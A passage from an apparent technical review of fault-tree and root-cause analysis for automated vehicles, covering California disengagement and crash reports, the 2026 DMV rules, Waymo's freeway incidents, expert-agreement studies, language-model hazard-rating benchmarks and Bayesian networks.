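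Fault injection can also test the AND gate. Even at the higher joint miss rate caused by fog, a log needs about 2,850 encounters for a 95% chance of containing the combined sensor fault at least once, but testers can produce the fault on demand. These tests don't show how often the faults occur in traffic, though, and an artificial fault may differ from a natural one. For example, covering a camera produces a black image that software can easily recognise, while fog produces a plausible image in which the pedestrian is hard to see.

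*Active Learning Omnivariate Decision Trees for Fault Diagnosis in Robotic Systems* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that chooses inputs, runs robot software on them and learns a decision tree that separates the inputs that cause a failure from the others. The algorithm then chooses new inputs where the tree's predictions are least certain, either close to the boundary between the two groups or far from any earlier test. Many bugs depend on two values at once, so the tree can test conditions such as x × y < 100 as well as limits on single values.

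On bugs from a self-driving cargo vehicle, a drone autopilot and a small ground robot, the new method was more accurate than an older one in all but two cases and needed 35–50% fewer tests. For one autopilot bug, the learned tree closely matched the condition in the code. Neither method could describe a bug that occurred when two inputs were not the sine and cosine of the same angle.

Since the algorithm sets the inputs itself, no hidden condition can influence both the inputs and the failure. But the researchers reproduced each bug as a small Python function, so the tests don't show how well the method works on a complete robot, where the same inputs may not always give the same result.

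### The causes of a particular failure

Accident investigators also need to know which of the faults present caused the accident. Caltais and colleagues use a theory by Halpern and Pearl to test whether the failure would still have occurred without a given event, with certain other events held fixed. The theory has three versions, which differ in what one may hold fixed.

Suppose the planner fails and the camera misses the pedestrian, but the lidar works. In the tree (camera AND lidar) OR planner, only the planner failure is a cause under the original version. In the equivalent tree (camera OR planner) AND (lidar OR planner), the camera miss is also a cause. Learning algorithms produce one tree or the other by convention, so the choice of algorithm could determine whether investigators blame the camera. Caltais and colleagues consider this dependence on the tree's structure desirable, because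 an intermediate gate represents a real event that could also have a cause missing from the model.

The two later versions don't count the camera miss as a cause in either tree. The most recent one depends only on the structure function and counts as causes the smallest sets of faults without which the vehicle would have braked. If all three faults are present, removing the planner failure alone would not have made the vehicle brake, so the cause is the planner failure together with either sensor fault.

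Investigators can use these definitions to assign causes precisely within a tree, but the definitions take the tree as given. If fog makes both the camera and the lidar miss an object and the tree has no event for fog, investigators will identify the two misses as the causes.

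## Faults in disengagement and crash records of automated vehicles

No published study appears to have learned a fault tree directly from the logs of automated vehicles. Manufacturers rarely publish such logs, so outside researchers have mostly used the short written reports that California requires. Since 2014, companies testing automated vehicles on the state's roads have had to report collisions. Until 2026, they also had to report disengagements, in which a vehicle switches from automated to manual driving during a test.

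### Reports before 2026

Under the former rule, the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, companies reported once a year on switches to manual driving that followed a detected failure of the technology or that safe operation required. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) lists the nine fields on the 2023 form. Eight cover circumstances such as the date, the vehicle, the type of road and who started the disengagement. Only the ninth, a free-text description of the cause, contains information about faults.

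Descriptions of disengagements can be very short. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (Zhang, Yang and Zhou, 2021) gives the examples "Planner not ready" from Volkswagen and "Disengage for a software discrepancy" from Waymo. Only someone with access to Volkswagen's logs could find out why the planner wasn't ready.

### The 2026 rules

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced new rules on 28 April 2026, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. They abolish disengagement reports. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV agrees with manufacturers that many disengagements are routine or precautionary and show little about safety. Under the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, companies that test vehicles now file these reports instead:

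| Report | What triggers it | Information about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| System failure, in tests with a driver | The driver takes over because of a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably | One of nine categories, such as software, hardware, weather or construction, with a description in plain language |
| Immobilisation, in tests without a driver | The vehicle stops in a traffic lane and a person has to intervene | How long it stood there and how people moved it |
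| Hard braking | The vehicle slows by at least 3 m/s, braking at more than 5 m/s² for half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Type of object detected, its distance and the closing speed |
| Collision | A crash that federal rules require companies to report | The full federal crash report |

The first three duties begin 120 days after the rules take effect, which would be late August 2026 if the rules took effect on the day they were announced. Researchers therefore have very little of the new data, and they can't simply append it to the old series.

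The change removes many uninformative reports, but it may also remove useful ones. Suppose a test driver brakes because the car has not reacted to a pedestrian in dark clothes. Under the old rule, this was a disengagement required for safety. The new rule requires a report only if the driver responded to a malfunction, and a company could argue that the camera and software worked as built. The definition includes cases where the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited", so whether the event is reported depends largely on how the company reads it. If neither the car nor the driver brakes and the pedestrian jumps aside, the company does not have to file any of the four reports.

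The rule for system failures requires companies to report the time, coordinates and cause, but not the software version, which the DMV can request when it investigates an incident. Testing is also only part of all automated driving. According to a California State Assembly paper, companies drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, while Waymo, which also runs a public service, has driven 61.5 million miles since 2023. Reporting duties differ by type of permit, as the law firm Covington explains in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

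### An early study of a million miles

Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2018), in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, analysed reports on 26 months of testing, from September 2014 to November 2016. Twelve manufacturers had reported 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents, and their 144 vehicles had driven 1,116,605 miles. The reports were scanned documents, some of them handwritten, in formats that varied by company and year. The researchers processed them in five steps:

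1. Text recognition software converted the scans, and the researchers transcribed those it could not read.
2. They brought the different formats into one common table.
3. They read through the descriptions several times and compiled a dictionary of phrases that point to particular faults.
4. Software gave each description the fault tag with which it shared the most keywords, or marked it as unknown.
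5. The researchers grouped the tags into machine learning and design faults, computing system faults, and unknown causes.

For example, Nissan reported that a car "didn't see the lead vehicle". The report received the tag "recognition system", which belongs to the machine learning group. A report of a frozen software module went into the computing group.

Banerjee and colleagues took the categories from a diagram they drew using technical documents, because manufacturers had not disclosed how their systems were built. The diagram shows how sensors, recognition software, planner, mechanical parts and human drivers influence each other. The tagging software only sorted reports into this expert-made structure. The researchers checked the dictionary by hand but don't report how often the tags were wrong.

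Their best-known result is that machine learning caused 64% of all disengagements, with about 44% due to perception and 20% due to planning and control. They left out Tesla, which gave almost no usable causes, and published the breakdown for four other companies:

| Company | Disengagements | Perception | Planning and control | Computing system | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 572 | 50% | 38% | 12% | 0% |
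| Waymo | 464 | 53% | 10% | 36% | 0% |
| Volkswagen | 260 | 3% | 0% | 83% | 14% |
| Nissan | 135 | 50% | 36% | 14% | 0% |

These four companies reported 1,431 disengagements. When their percentages are weighted by the number of reports, 921 of these disengagements (64%) fall in the two machine learning columns. The headline figure therefore seems to cover only about a quarter of the 5,328 disengagements. The paper gives no breakdown for Mercedes-Benz or Bosch, which together reported 3,427.

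The result also depends on what counts as a perception fault. Banerjee and colleagues include undetected construction zones, cyclists, rain and sun glare, because the system has to interpret all of them from sensor data. They also put Waymo's standard phrase about "a recklessly behaving road user" in the machine learning group. Another analyst could reasonably blame the road user instead, which would lower the share of faults attributed to machine learning.

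### Company definitions and changing software

Waymo reported one disengagement per 2,285 miles, while Bosch reported more than one per mile. Mercedes-Benz and Bosch together drove 0.4% of the miles and reported nearly two thirds of the disengagements. Bosch listed all of its disengagements as planned tests, so the difference partly reflects what each company was testing. Banerjee and colleagues warn that companies can interpret "failure" and "safe operation" differently and may underreport events. Some entries are doubtful, such as a reaction time of almost four hours for a Volkswagen driver.

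A falling disengagement rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer accidents. Between the two reporting periods in the study, Waymo's disengagement rate fell from one per 1,244 miles to one per 5,170. Its accidents rose from 9 to 16, and its accident rate rose from one per 47,000 miles to one per 40,000. There were too few accidents to tell whether the true rate rose or fell, but the recorded rate clearly did not improve fourfold as the disengagement rate did.

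Waymo's software presumably changed a great deal over those two periods. Pooling the reports mixes faults that engineers have fixed with faults that remain, so a fault tree learned from the pooled reports would not describe any actual version of the vehicle.

Banerjee and colleagues also conclude that automated vehicles had 15 to 4,000 times as many accidents per mile as human drivers. This range is unreliable for three reasons:

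- The lower end comes from a slip in the decimal point. For Nissan, the paper divides 3.057 × 10⁻⁴ accidents per mile by the human rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and gives 15, but the answer is 153. The lowest correct value in the table is Waymo's, at about 21.
- The researchers estimated accidents per mile indirectly, from the median disengagement rate of each company's cars. Dividing accidents by miles gives a ratio of about 12 for Waymo and 700 for GM Cruise, instead of 21 and 4,400.
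- As they acknowledge, the human figure covers only crashes on highways and freeways, while the companies had to report every crash on any road.

All the recorded accidents happened at low speed near junctions on city streets, and none caused serious injury.

### Extracting cause and effect from text

Keyword matching fails when a company words a fault in a new way. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a language model called ELECTRA to mark the cause and the effect in each description. Its training data were Wikipedia and books, then general examples of cause and effect, and finally California reports that three student workers had labelled. For example, in "driver disengagement due to planning discrepancy", "driver disengagement" is the effect and "planning discrepancy" is the cause. The researchers sorted the causes into nine categories, including perception, planning, other drivers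 and the environment.

The study analysed 14,282 reports from 2014 to 2020. Test drivers started more than 80% of the disengagements, and errors in the automated system led to more than 75%. The student workers' labels scored above 0.9 out of 1 for quality, but the scores measure how well the workers identified the cause named in the text, and nobody checked whether the company had named the right cause.

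Zhang and colleagues removed descriptions of fewer than five words to reduce noise, which may have affected these percentages. Three of the six examples they print from the unfiltered data are that short: "Planner not ready", "Follower Output Invalid" and "Motion planning timed out". The vehicle started two of these disengagements, and the data don't show who started the third. If short messages mostly come from the system, removing them overstates the share of disengagements that test drivers started.

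The study also found a significant relationship between who started a disengagement and its cause. Some relationship is expected because drivers and software detect different faults. A driver can see the car drifting out of its lane, but only the software can detect that a process has stopped responding. The software cannot, however, detect a pedestrian it has missed.

Ward examined the 6,584 reports for 2023 and found only 312 different descriptions. Most companies used their own templates. Ward applied a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, then sorted the descriptions into eight clusters and named the clusters by hand. More than half the reports fell into one cluster. In 1,926 of these reports, or 29% of the year's total, the stated cause was wrong predictions that led to an unsatisfactory motion plan. A single company that disengages often and reuses one template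 could account for much of that figure.

Some descriptions in this cluster listed several problems, and six of the eight combinations included the motion plan. Ward takes this as a sign that errors in one component affect others. These reports come closest to providing the information needed to build a fault tree, but they don't show how the problems were related. A perception error may have caused the bad plan, or the two may have been separate faults that were harmful only together. A fault tree would show a chain in the first case and an AND gate in the second.

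Road types are another source of confusion. Ward cites a study of reports up to November 2018 as evidence that systems disengage less on streets than on freeways, and suggests that city traffic poses fewer unforeseen challenges. But Zhang and colleagues describe what appears to be the same study as finding that disengagements on streets were more likely to be started by the test driver, which doesn't show which type of road is harder for the system.

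Comparing disengagement rates across road types requires the miles driven on each. For example, a company that reports 30 disengagements in 9,000 miles on streets and 10 in 1,000 miles on freeways has fewer disengagements on freeways, but at three times the rate. Banerjee and colleagues split the miles by road type, but only some manufacturers stated it. The new monthly mileage reports list miles by vehicle and permit, but not by road type. Failure reports now include coordinates, so researchers can look up where each failure happened, but not how often the fleet passed that place without one.

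### What a list of causes leaves out

In the pedestrian tree, the vehicle fails to brake in about 300 of a million encounters. Suppose a test driver takes over every time and the company reports one cause for each takeover. The company would attribute about 200 failures to perception and 97 to the planner, and could attribute the last three to either. An analyst who counted these reports correctly could conclude that perception causes two thirds of the failures.

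This result amounts to a fault tree with a single OR gate, "perception or planner". It doesn't show that perception fails only if the camera and the lidar both miss the pedestrian. Reports that listed the state of every component would show this combination, because cut sets can be read from records of failures alone. A description such as "perception issue" leaves out those states.

The reports also omit the 29,597 encounters in which one sensor missed the pedestrian and the vehicle still braked. Without them, nobody can work out how reliable each sensor is. If a camera misses 1% of pedestrians and a lidar misses 2%, both miss the pedestrian in about 200 of every million encounters, the same number as when the camera misses 0.1% and the lidar misses 20%. The reports would look identical in both cases, although in the second, engineers should clearly start with the lidar.

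### The closest work to a vehicle fault tree

Several studies come close to learning a fault tree for a vehicle, but each lacks an essential part. Verkuil used logs from heaters, and De Fazio and colleagues used logs from a simulation. *SDVDiag* produced causal graphs for valet parking instead of fault trees, and Hutchison and colleagues covered only individual software bugs. For road vehicles in public traffic, Banerjee and colleagues come closest. They placed reported faults in a diagram of the whole system, but they drew the diagram themselves instead of learning it from data.

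They also used the diagram to trace individual accidents. In one, a Waymo car was approaching a junction in Mountain View when a pedestrian started to cross:

1. The car decided to yield but did not stop.
2. The test driver took over as a precaution.
3. A car ahead was also yielding, and another car, behind in the next lane, was changing lanes.
4. The test driver could do little except brake, and the car behind hit the Waymo.

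The disengagement report listed a reckless road user or an incorrect prediction of behaviour as the cause. The driver behind was legally at fault. Banerjee and colleagues instead attribute the accident to the perception system, which did not recognise the changing situation in time, so the planner made an inadequate decision.

These explanations are compatible, because several conditions had to coincide. But we can't tell from the report which of them were necessary. If the Waymo had braked earlier, the driver behind might have had time to stop, or might have hit it anyway. An investigator could explore this by replaying the accident in a simulator and changing one action at a time, but would need the positions and speeds of all the vehicles. Ward describes an attempt to build simulated tests from reports up to 2022. The researchers found the texts very repetitive and often too short to reconstruct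 what had happened.

The California DMV requires test vehicles to save sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and manufacturers must keep the data for three years. The department can request camera footage, tracks of other road users, and the steering and braking commands. These records would allow much better root-cause analysis, but they cover only collisions. A fault tree learned from them alone would have the same selection problem already described for fleets that upload only their failures.

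### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Deployment can reveal a weakness before it causes a crash. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several had driven into active construction zones. A widely shared video also showed a car trying to get past a police traffic break, which *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Campbell, 2026) describes as a Highway Patrol vehicle slowing the traffic behind it. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets. According to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), the company says that no collisions or injuries resulted from the incidents.

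The DMV acted without waiting for a crash because it deemed the freeway driving an "imminent hazard". Under the state's new rules, this means a substantial likelihood of severe injury if a company continues to operate during the investigation.

Engineers had long known that construction zones were a hazard. They are the first example in the definition of the "environment" tag that Banerjee and colleagues used for reports from 2014 to 2016. A scenario list that included construction zones would have covered this hazard, but the cars still handled some closures badly.

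The news reports don't identify the fault. The cars may not have detected the cones, may have detected them and still planned a path between them, or may have relied on a map that showed the lane as open. Each of these would be a different basic event in the fault tree and require a different repair. Cars that run the same software share its faults, so repeated incidents may have a single cause.

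If the same thing had happened during driverless testing, the four regular reports might not have included it. There would have been no test driver to take over and no collision, and a car that drives through a closure without braking hard is neither immobilised nor reportable for its braking. The California DMV has other ways to learn of such cases. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when an automated vehicle appears to break a traffic law, and the department can question a company about credible reports from the public, including online posts.

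### What a low crash rate can hide

The freeway ban came less than two months after Waymo published favourable crash figures. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That works out to about 185 injury crashes for Waymo, compared with about 1,026 expected for human drivers.

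An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo vehicles crashed less often than human drivers. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers. Waymo's rate implies about 64 crashes, and allowing for chance variation in that count alone, the reduction is between about 60% and 76%.

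The two human crash rates are not directly comparable. Waymo's figures imply 3.8 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, almost as many as the institute's 4.06 crashes, even though many crashes injure nobody. The studies must have counted crashes differently or compared different driving. Both still found a large difference in Waymo's favour, which is good evidence that its cars crash less often than human drivers on the roads where they have operated.

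A crash rate doesn't show what causes the remaining crashes, because different fault trees can produce the same rate. The vehicle in the pedestrian example would have the same failure rate if its sensors were perfect and its planner failed three times as often, but improving its camera would then not lower that rate.

An overall rate can also hide a serious fault in a rare situation. Suppose Waymo's cars entered a closed construction area once every million miles, and one in a hundred of these entries led to an injury crash. Over 271 million miles, the cars would enter such areas 271 times, causing about three of the 185 injury crashes. Chance can change a count of 185 by about 27 in either direction, so three crashes would be too few to reveal the fault in the total.

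The average also depends on where the fleet drives. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports the institute's finding that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. If a company moves more of its driving to freeways or a harder city, its overall rate can change even though the software stays the same.

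To find the fault behind the construction zone incidents, engineers would need to compare the cars that entered closures with those that passed similar closures correctly. They would need logs of what each car detected and planned, including on the many trips where nothing went wrong, which California's public reports don't cover.

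## Comparing learned analyses with expert ones

Nobody has a correct fault tree for a real vehicle, so engineers tend to judge a learned safety model by how well it matches what experts would have produced. That works only as far as experts agree. If two expert teams' estimates of the same part's failure rate differ by a factor of 100, a learned rate ten times higher than one of the estimates may still be right.

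### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

The most detailed test of expert agreement comes from the chemical industry. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports on seven European teams that analysed the same ammonia storage plant. All the teams had the same documents, visited the site once and could ask the staff questions. Six estimated how often each of eleven accidents would happen.

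For one accident, the highest estimate was 25,000 times the lowest. Some of the disagreement came from different input values rather than differences in expertise. One team had assumed that a pipe was 10 metres long, and another had assumed 900 metres for the same pipe. The coordinators therefore set common values for the pipe lengths, operating hours and number of deliveries, and the teams recalculated. The table shows the highest estimate divided by the lowest for five of the accidents.

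| Accident | First estimates | With shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe breaks on a distribution line | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 620 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

Lauridsen and colleagues write that the range shrank to one or two powers of ten for everything except the truck's unloading arm. The ship's arm and the truck's tank are also exceptions, according to their figures. The range for the tank grew because one team's new estimate was more than 600 times its old one.

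Shared facts don't always help, as the estimates for the truck's arm show. One team considered four causes: a broken arm, a truck that moves during unloading, a defective flange and a badly connected flange. It found published failure data only for the broken arm, so it guessed the figures for the other three, and those guesses dominated its result. Its estimate was 350 times the next highest. That may well be too high, but leaving out moving trucks lowers an estimate without making it more accurate.

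The exercise could measure only how much the estimates disagreed, because nobody knew the plant's true accident rates. Some estimates must still have been far off, because when two differ by a factor of 620, at least one is wrong by a factor of about 25 or more. Lauridsen and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which each team's own margin of error was much narrower than the spread between teams, so the experts were too confident.

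The teams agreed more on rankings than on rates. With shared assumptions, all six put the ship's unloading arm first, although their rates ranged from once in 125 years to once in 77,000 years. The seventh team counted how many independent events each accident required instead of estimating rates. This is like ranking minimal cut sets by size. It put the ship's arm among the least likely accidents and the truck's tank, which most of the others ranked last, among the most likely. The coordinators object that such a count means little without judging how good each safeguard is. For example, four safeguards that each fail 10% of the time fail together once in 10,000 cases, far more often than one safeguard that fails once in a million.

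*Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) reviews four similar exercises that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had run for nuclear power. Two of them dealt with problems that also affect learned fault trees. In the *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987), ten teams analysed dependent failures in the auxiliary feedwater system of the Grohnde reactor in Germany. The other exercise was on human error and had fifteen teams from eleven countries, according to *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988).

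### Agreement on automotive hazards

Car makers use ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, to rate hazards from malfunctions by severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E0 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3). A C3 rating means that fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm. A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). The levels run from QM, for which ordinary quality management is enough, through A, B and C to D, the strictest.

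If no rating is zero, the table is equivalent to adding the three ratings. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. Changing one rating by one step can therefore change the ASIL by one level and change how much testing the standard recommends.

Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, tested how consistently practitioners apply the scheme. Twelve people with functional safety experience formed three groups and rated two hazardous events for a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h: driving into a pedestrian or cyclist, and braking without reason. The groups rated both events in four rounds, and some members changed groups after the first and third. Before the third round, everyone received written rules for severity and controllability.

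| Round | Rules | Largest gap for the collision | Largest gap for the braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 2 levels | 2 levels |
| 2 | no | 3 levels | 1 level |
| 3 | yes | 2 levels | 2 levels |
| 4 | yes | 2 levels | none |

If three groups each picked one of the five levels at random, they would differ by 2.4 levels on average. These groups differed by 2.0 levels without the rules and by 1.5 with them. The improvement could easily be due to chance, since there were so few ratings, or to practice, since the groups rated the same two events each time.

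The only case of full agreement was the braking event, which all three groups rated ASIL A in the last round, but one group chose S2 for severity and the others chose S1. Either severity can give the sum of 7 that corresponds to ASIL A, for example with S1, E4 and C2 or with S2, E4 and C1.

Groups can also agree on a wrong rating. In some cases, the rules class a pod travelling at less than 11 km/h as harder to control than one travelling at 11 to 16 km/h, even when the distance and time to collision are the same. This seems backwards, because a slower vehicle needs less room to stop. Khastgir and colleagues told participants not to question the rules, so groups that applied them perfectly would have agreed on a doubtful rating.

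The exposure result matters most for scenario mining. Khastgir and colleagues supplied no rule for rating exposure because they expected everyone to choose E4, but for the collision, exposure ratings varied more than those for severity or controllability. Recordings can often settle the exposure rating. E4 applies to situations that occur on almost every drive, E3 to those that occur at least once a month, E2 to a few times a year and E1 to less than once a year. These classes are so broad that a search with mediocre precision and recall is good enough for common situations. Cut-ins, found nearly five times an hour, would belong in E4 even if the true rate were half that. For a rare situation, the rule of three suggests that the amount a typical driver drives in about three years, without a single case, would support E1. A fleet could record that much driving in days. Controllability is harder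 to measure because logs rarely show what other drivers would have done.

### Language models that rate hazards

Language models can also write hazard ratings and fault trees. An algorithm such as LIFT derives a tree from a table of recorded faults, and anyone can check how well the tree fits the table. A language model instead draws on its training text and the request. Unless someone gives it records from the vehicle, its answer contains no new evidence about that vehicle and is closer to a draft by a well-read engineer.

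*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of such drafts. Its benchmark has 3,000 cases from industrial projects, 1,000 of which form the test set. Every case involves the same malfunction, unrequested drive force, but the road, weather, speeds and distances vary. The model must describe the hazardous event, the resulting hazard and the people at risk. It then rates exposure, severity and controllability, which determine the ASIL.

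The reference answers come from certified safety engineers who had analysed the cases in workshops. Two engineers reviewed each case for the benchmark and agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest. Agreement was far lower in the pod experiment, but the groups there started from scratch, whereas these reviewers had trained on shared definitions and were checking existing ratings. It is easier to accept someone's rating than to arrive at the same one independently. The heater specialists who approved of the learned trees were also judging existing analyses. The 90% therefore doesn't measure how well a human engineer would do on the test, which Wu and colleagues don't report.

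The study tested nine models, each with two kinds of prompt, and compared them with a few simple rules, such as rating any collision with a pedestrian or cyclist S3. The scores are macro-F1, which averages F1 over all classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

| Rating | Best model | Simple rules | Model and prompt combinations that the rules beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 | 0 of 18 |
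| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 | 12 of 18 |
| Controllability | 0.216 | 0.145 | 13 of 18 |
| ASIL | 0.261 | 0.171 | 5 of 18 |

In one case, a car is slowing from 40 km/h and a pedestrian is crossing 33 metres ahead. The engineers rated controllability C1 because the car would need about three seconds to cover that distance at its current speed. The model's rating was C3, apparently based mainly on how bad the collision would be. With S3 and E4, this raised the overall rating from ASIL B to ASIL D. An overly strict rating costs money, but one that is too lenient can leave a dangerous fault with too little testing.

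Lenient errors became much more common when the prompt asked the models to write out their reasoning first. Of the cases that engineers rated A, B or C, the share that the models rated QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0% across all nine models. Accuracy, the share of correct ASILs, still went up for most models. QM is the most common rating in the data, so a model that uses it more often gets more ratings right while missing more of the dangerous cases. A company that compares models only by accuracy could therefore choose a less safe one.

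Another language model, Qwen3.6-Max, scored the written descriptions by comparing them with the engineers' texts. To check these scores, certified engineers rated 180 of the outputs, and their ratings correlated strongly with the model's (0.81 to 0.95, depending on the criterion). Most of the models tested scored close to 1 for naming the people at risk, but the best score for the chain of events that leads to the hazard was 0.20.

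Wu and colleagues conclude that the models generally do well at describing hazardous events, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 0.20. If the lowest mark on the judge's five-point scale counts as 0 and the highest as 1, 0.20 corresponds to 1.8 out of 5. However, the models may have lost some points for omitting details they weren't given. In one printed example, the engineers' text mentions a downhill road and a car 33 metres ahead, and the model left out both. The scenario gives the distance but not the slope, so a model that received only this description had no information about the slope.

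The test also gives each model the malfunction and the hazard it creates, so it doesn't measure whether a model would identify hazards that engineers had overlooked. That would be one of the best reasons to use one. Newer models have since come out and may score higher.

### Language models and fault trees

*JFTA-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can use a fault tree to diagnose a fault. The model receives a complete tree and talks to a simulated user who describes symptoms vaguely. At each turn, it can ask about one fault or suggest a repair. Partway through, the user corrects an earlier statement, and the model must work out which of its conclusions no longer hold.

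A case counts as solved only if the model finds exactly the right set of faults. The researchers chose the faults in advance, so scoring doesn't require a judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 53.76% of the 3,130 cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2, the best open model, solved 41.40%. The scoring is strict, since a model that found each fault independently 81% of the time would solve about 53% of the cases with three faults. Wang and colleagues attribute most failures to poor planning during conversations that average about 41 turns.

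This tests whether a model can diagnose failures with a given tree, so a high score wouldn't show that the model can build one. Experts wrote the trees for three failure scenarios, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the other 123, which experts then reviewed. The review may have removed logical errors, but nobody compared the trees with failures of real machines.

Shetiya, Garikapati and Sohoni (2024) made an early attempt to generate fault trees with language models, and their results show what can go wrong. In *FTA generation using GenAI with an Autonomy sensor Usecase*, they asked three chatbots for a fault tree of a lidar sensor. Gemini and ChatGPT didn't produce a usable diagram, but Perplexity wrote code for a drawing program. Its first tree had 17 basic events, including overheating, mirror damage and bad weather, all joined by OR gates, so any one of them could make the lidar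 fail.

The researchers then asked for standard gate symbols and pasted in the drawing program's error messages until the diagram displayed correctly. None of these messages concerned how a lidar works, but the final tree had only six basic events, and two of its gates had changed from OR to AND. In this tree, a worn-out laser makes the lidar fail only if the power supply also has problems, and bad weather does so only if there is also direct sunlight. If each event had a probability of 1%, the change from OR to AND would reduce the calculated probability of a hardware failure from about 2% to 0.01%.

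Shetiya and colleagues judged the result themselves, without a reference tree, and concluded that the model understands AND and OR gates. An engineer who knew lidars could have found the error quickly. Davidson and colleagues were more careful in RefAV, where annotators compared the model's scenario definitions with video clips.

### Expert structure with measured numbers

Experts and data can also supply different parts of the same model. Experts know how the components connect and how faults could combine in ways that have never occurred, while data can be used to estimate how often the common faults happen. A Bayesian network can combine both kinds of knowledge. It is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects and a table for each event that gives its probability for every combination of its causes.

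Engineers can convert any fault tree into such a network. Each basic event keeps its probability, and each gate becomes an event whose table contains only zeros and ones. For an AND gate, the table has a one only where all the inputs occur. Engineers can then add what the tree left out. In the pedestrian example, they could add fog as a cause of both camera and lidar misses, using the miss rates for foggy and clear weather from the earlier table. The network then gives the correct probability that both sensors miss the pedestrian, 0.00105.

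The network also gives the probability of a cause when an effect has been observed. Fog is present in 5% of all encounters. If both sensors have missed the pedestrian, the probability of fog is 0.05 × 0.02 / 0.00105, or about 95%.

*Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Dai and Kantarci, 2025) presents a network of this kind for collisions of automated vehicles, and *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Dai, 2025) describes it in more detail. The tree has 29 basic events in five groups: sensors, perception, decision-making, motion control and outside influences such as weather. Its structure comes from earlier publications and expert opinion.

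Dai and Kantarci assigned random failure rates to the basic events, within an upper limit of 100 FIT for collisions, rather than taking the rates from vehicle data. One FIT is one failure per billion hours. The limit comes from a design target for hardware with an ASIL B rating, so it doesn't estimate how often automated vehicles crash. The insurance institute's rate for Waymo, 1.28 crashes per million miles, would be about 26,000 FIT at an average speed of 20 mph, although not every crash comes from a fault in the car.

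The network was validated by checking that it gives the same collision probability as the fault tree, 0.001. This value follows from the 100 FIT limit, which over the assumed 10,000 hours of operation gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.001), or about 0.001. The match shows that the conversion worked, but it can't show that the tree is complete or the rates realistic, because the network was converted from the same expert-built tree it is compared with.

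Their main finding is that perception contributes most to the risk of collision, accounting for 46.06 of the 100 FIT. (One passage in the thesis gives 40.06, but the individual rates add up to 46.06.) This result mostly reflects how finely the experts divided each part of the vehicle. Eighteen basic events can each cause a collision alone, and eight of them belong to perception. If all eighteen had the same rate, perception would account for 44 FIT. If the experts had described braking and steering with eight such events and perception with three, motion control would have contributed most.

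*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) draws on both expert knowledge and data. The researchers built a Bayesian network from the laws of vehicle motion and the layout of the driving software, then combined it with results from injected faults. They used the network to predict which of 98,400 possible faults would leave the car too little room to stop, rather than trying them all. In less than four hours, this led them to 561 faults with the greatest effect on safety. They put the speed-up at 3,690 times, so the full search would have taken more than a year and a half. They could test a prediction without relying on anyone's opinion by injecting the fault and watching what the car did.

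### Updating an expert's estimate

Engineers can also combine an expert's estimate of a single probability with new counts from the logs. Bayes' theorem gives the updated probability of a hypothesis H after some evidence:

P(H | evidence) = P(evidence | H) × P(H) / P(evidence)

For a failure probability, the calculation becomes simple if one treats the expert's estimate as if it came from earlier encounters. Suppose an expert believes that the camera misses 1% of pedestrians and is as sure of this as if the camera had missed 10 out of 1,000. Annotators then label 1,000 new encounters and find 30 misses. The updated estimate is

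(10 + 30) / (1,000 + 1,000) = 2%

The expert's belief is a beta distribution with parameters 10 and 990. The updated distribution has parameters 40 and 1,960, and its 95% interval runs from about 1.4% to 2.7%. With the original figures for the lidar and the planner, the probability that the vehicle fails to brake rises from 3 to 5 in 10,000 encounters.

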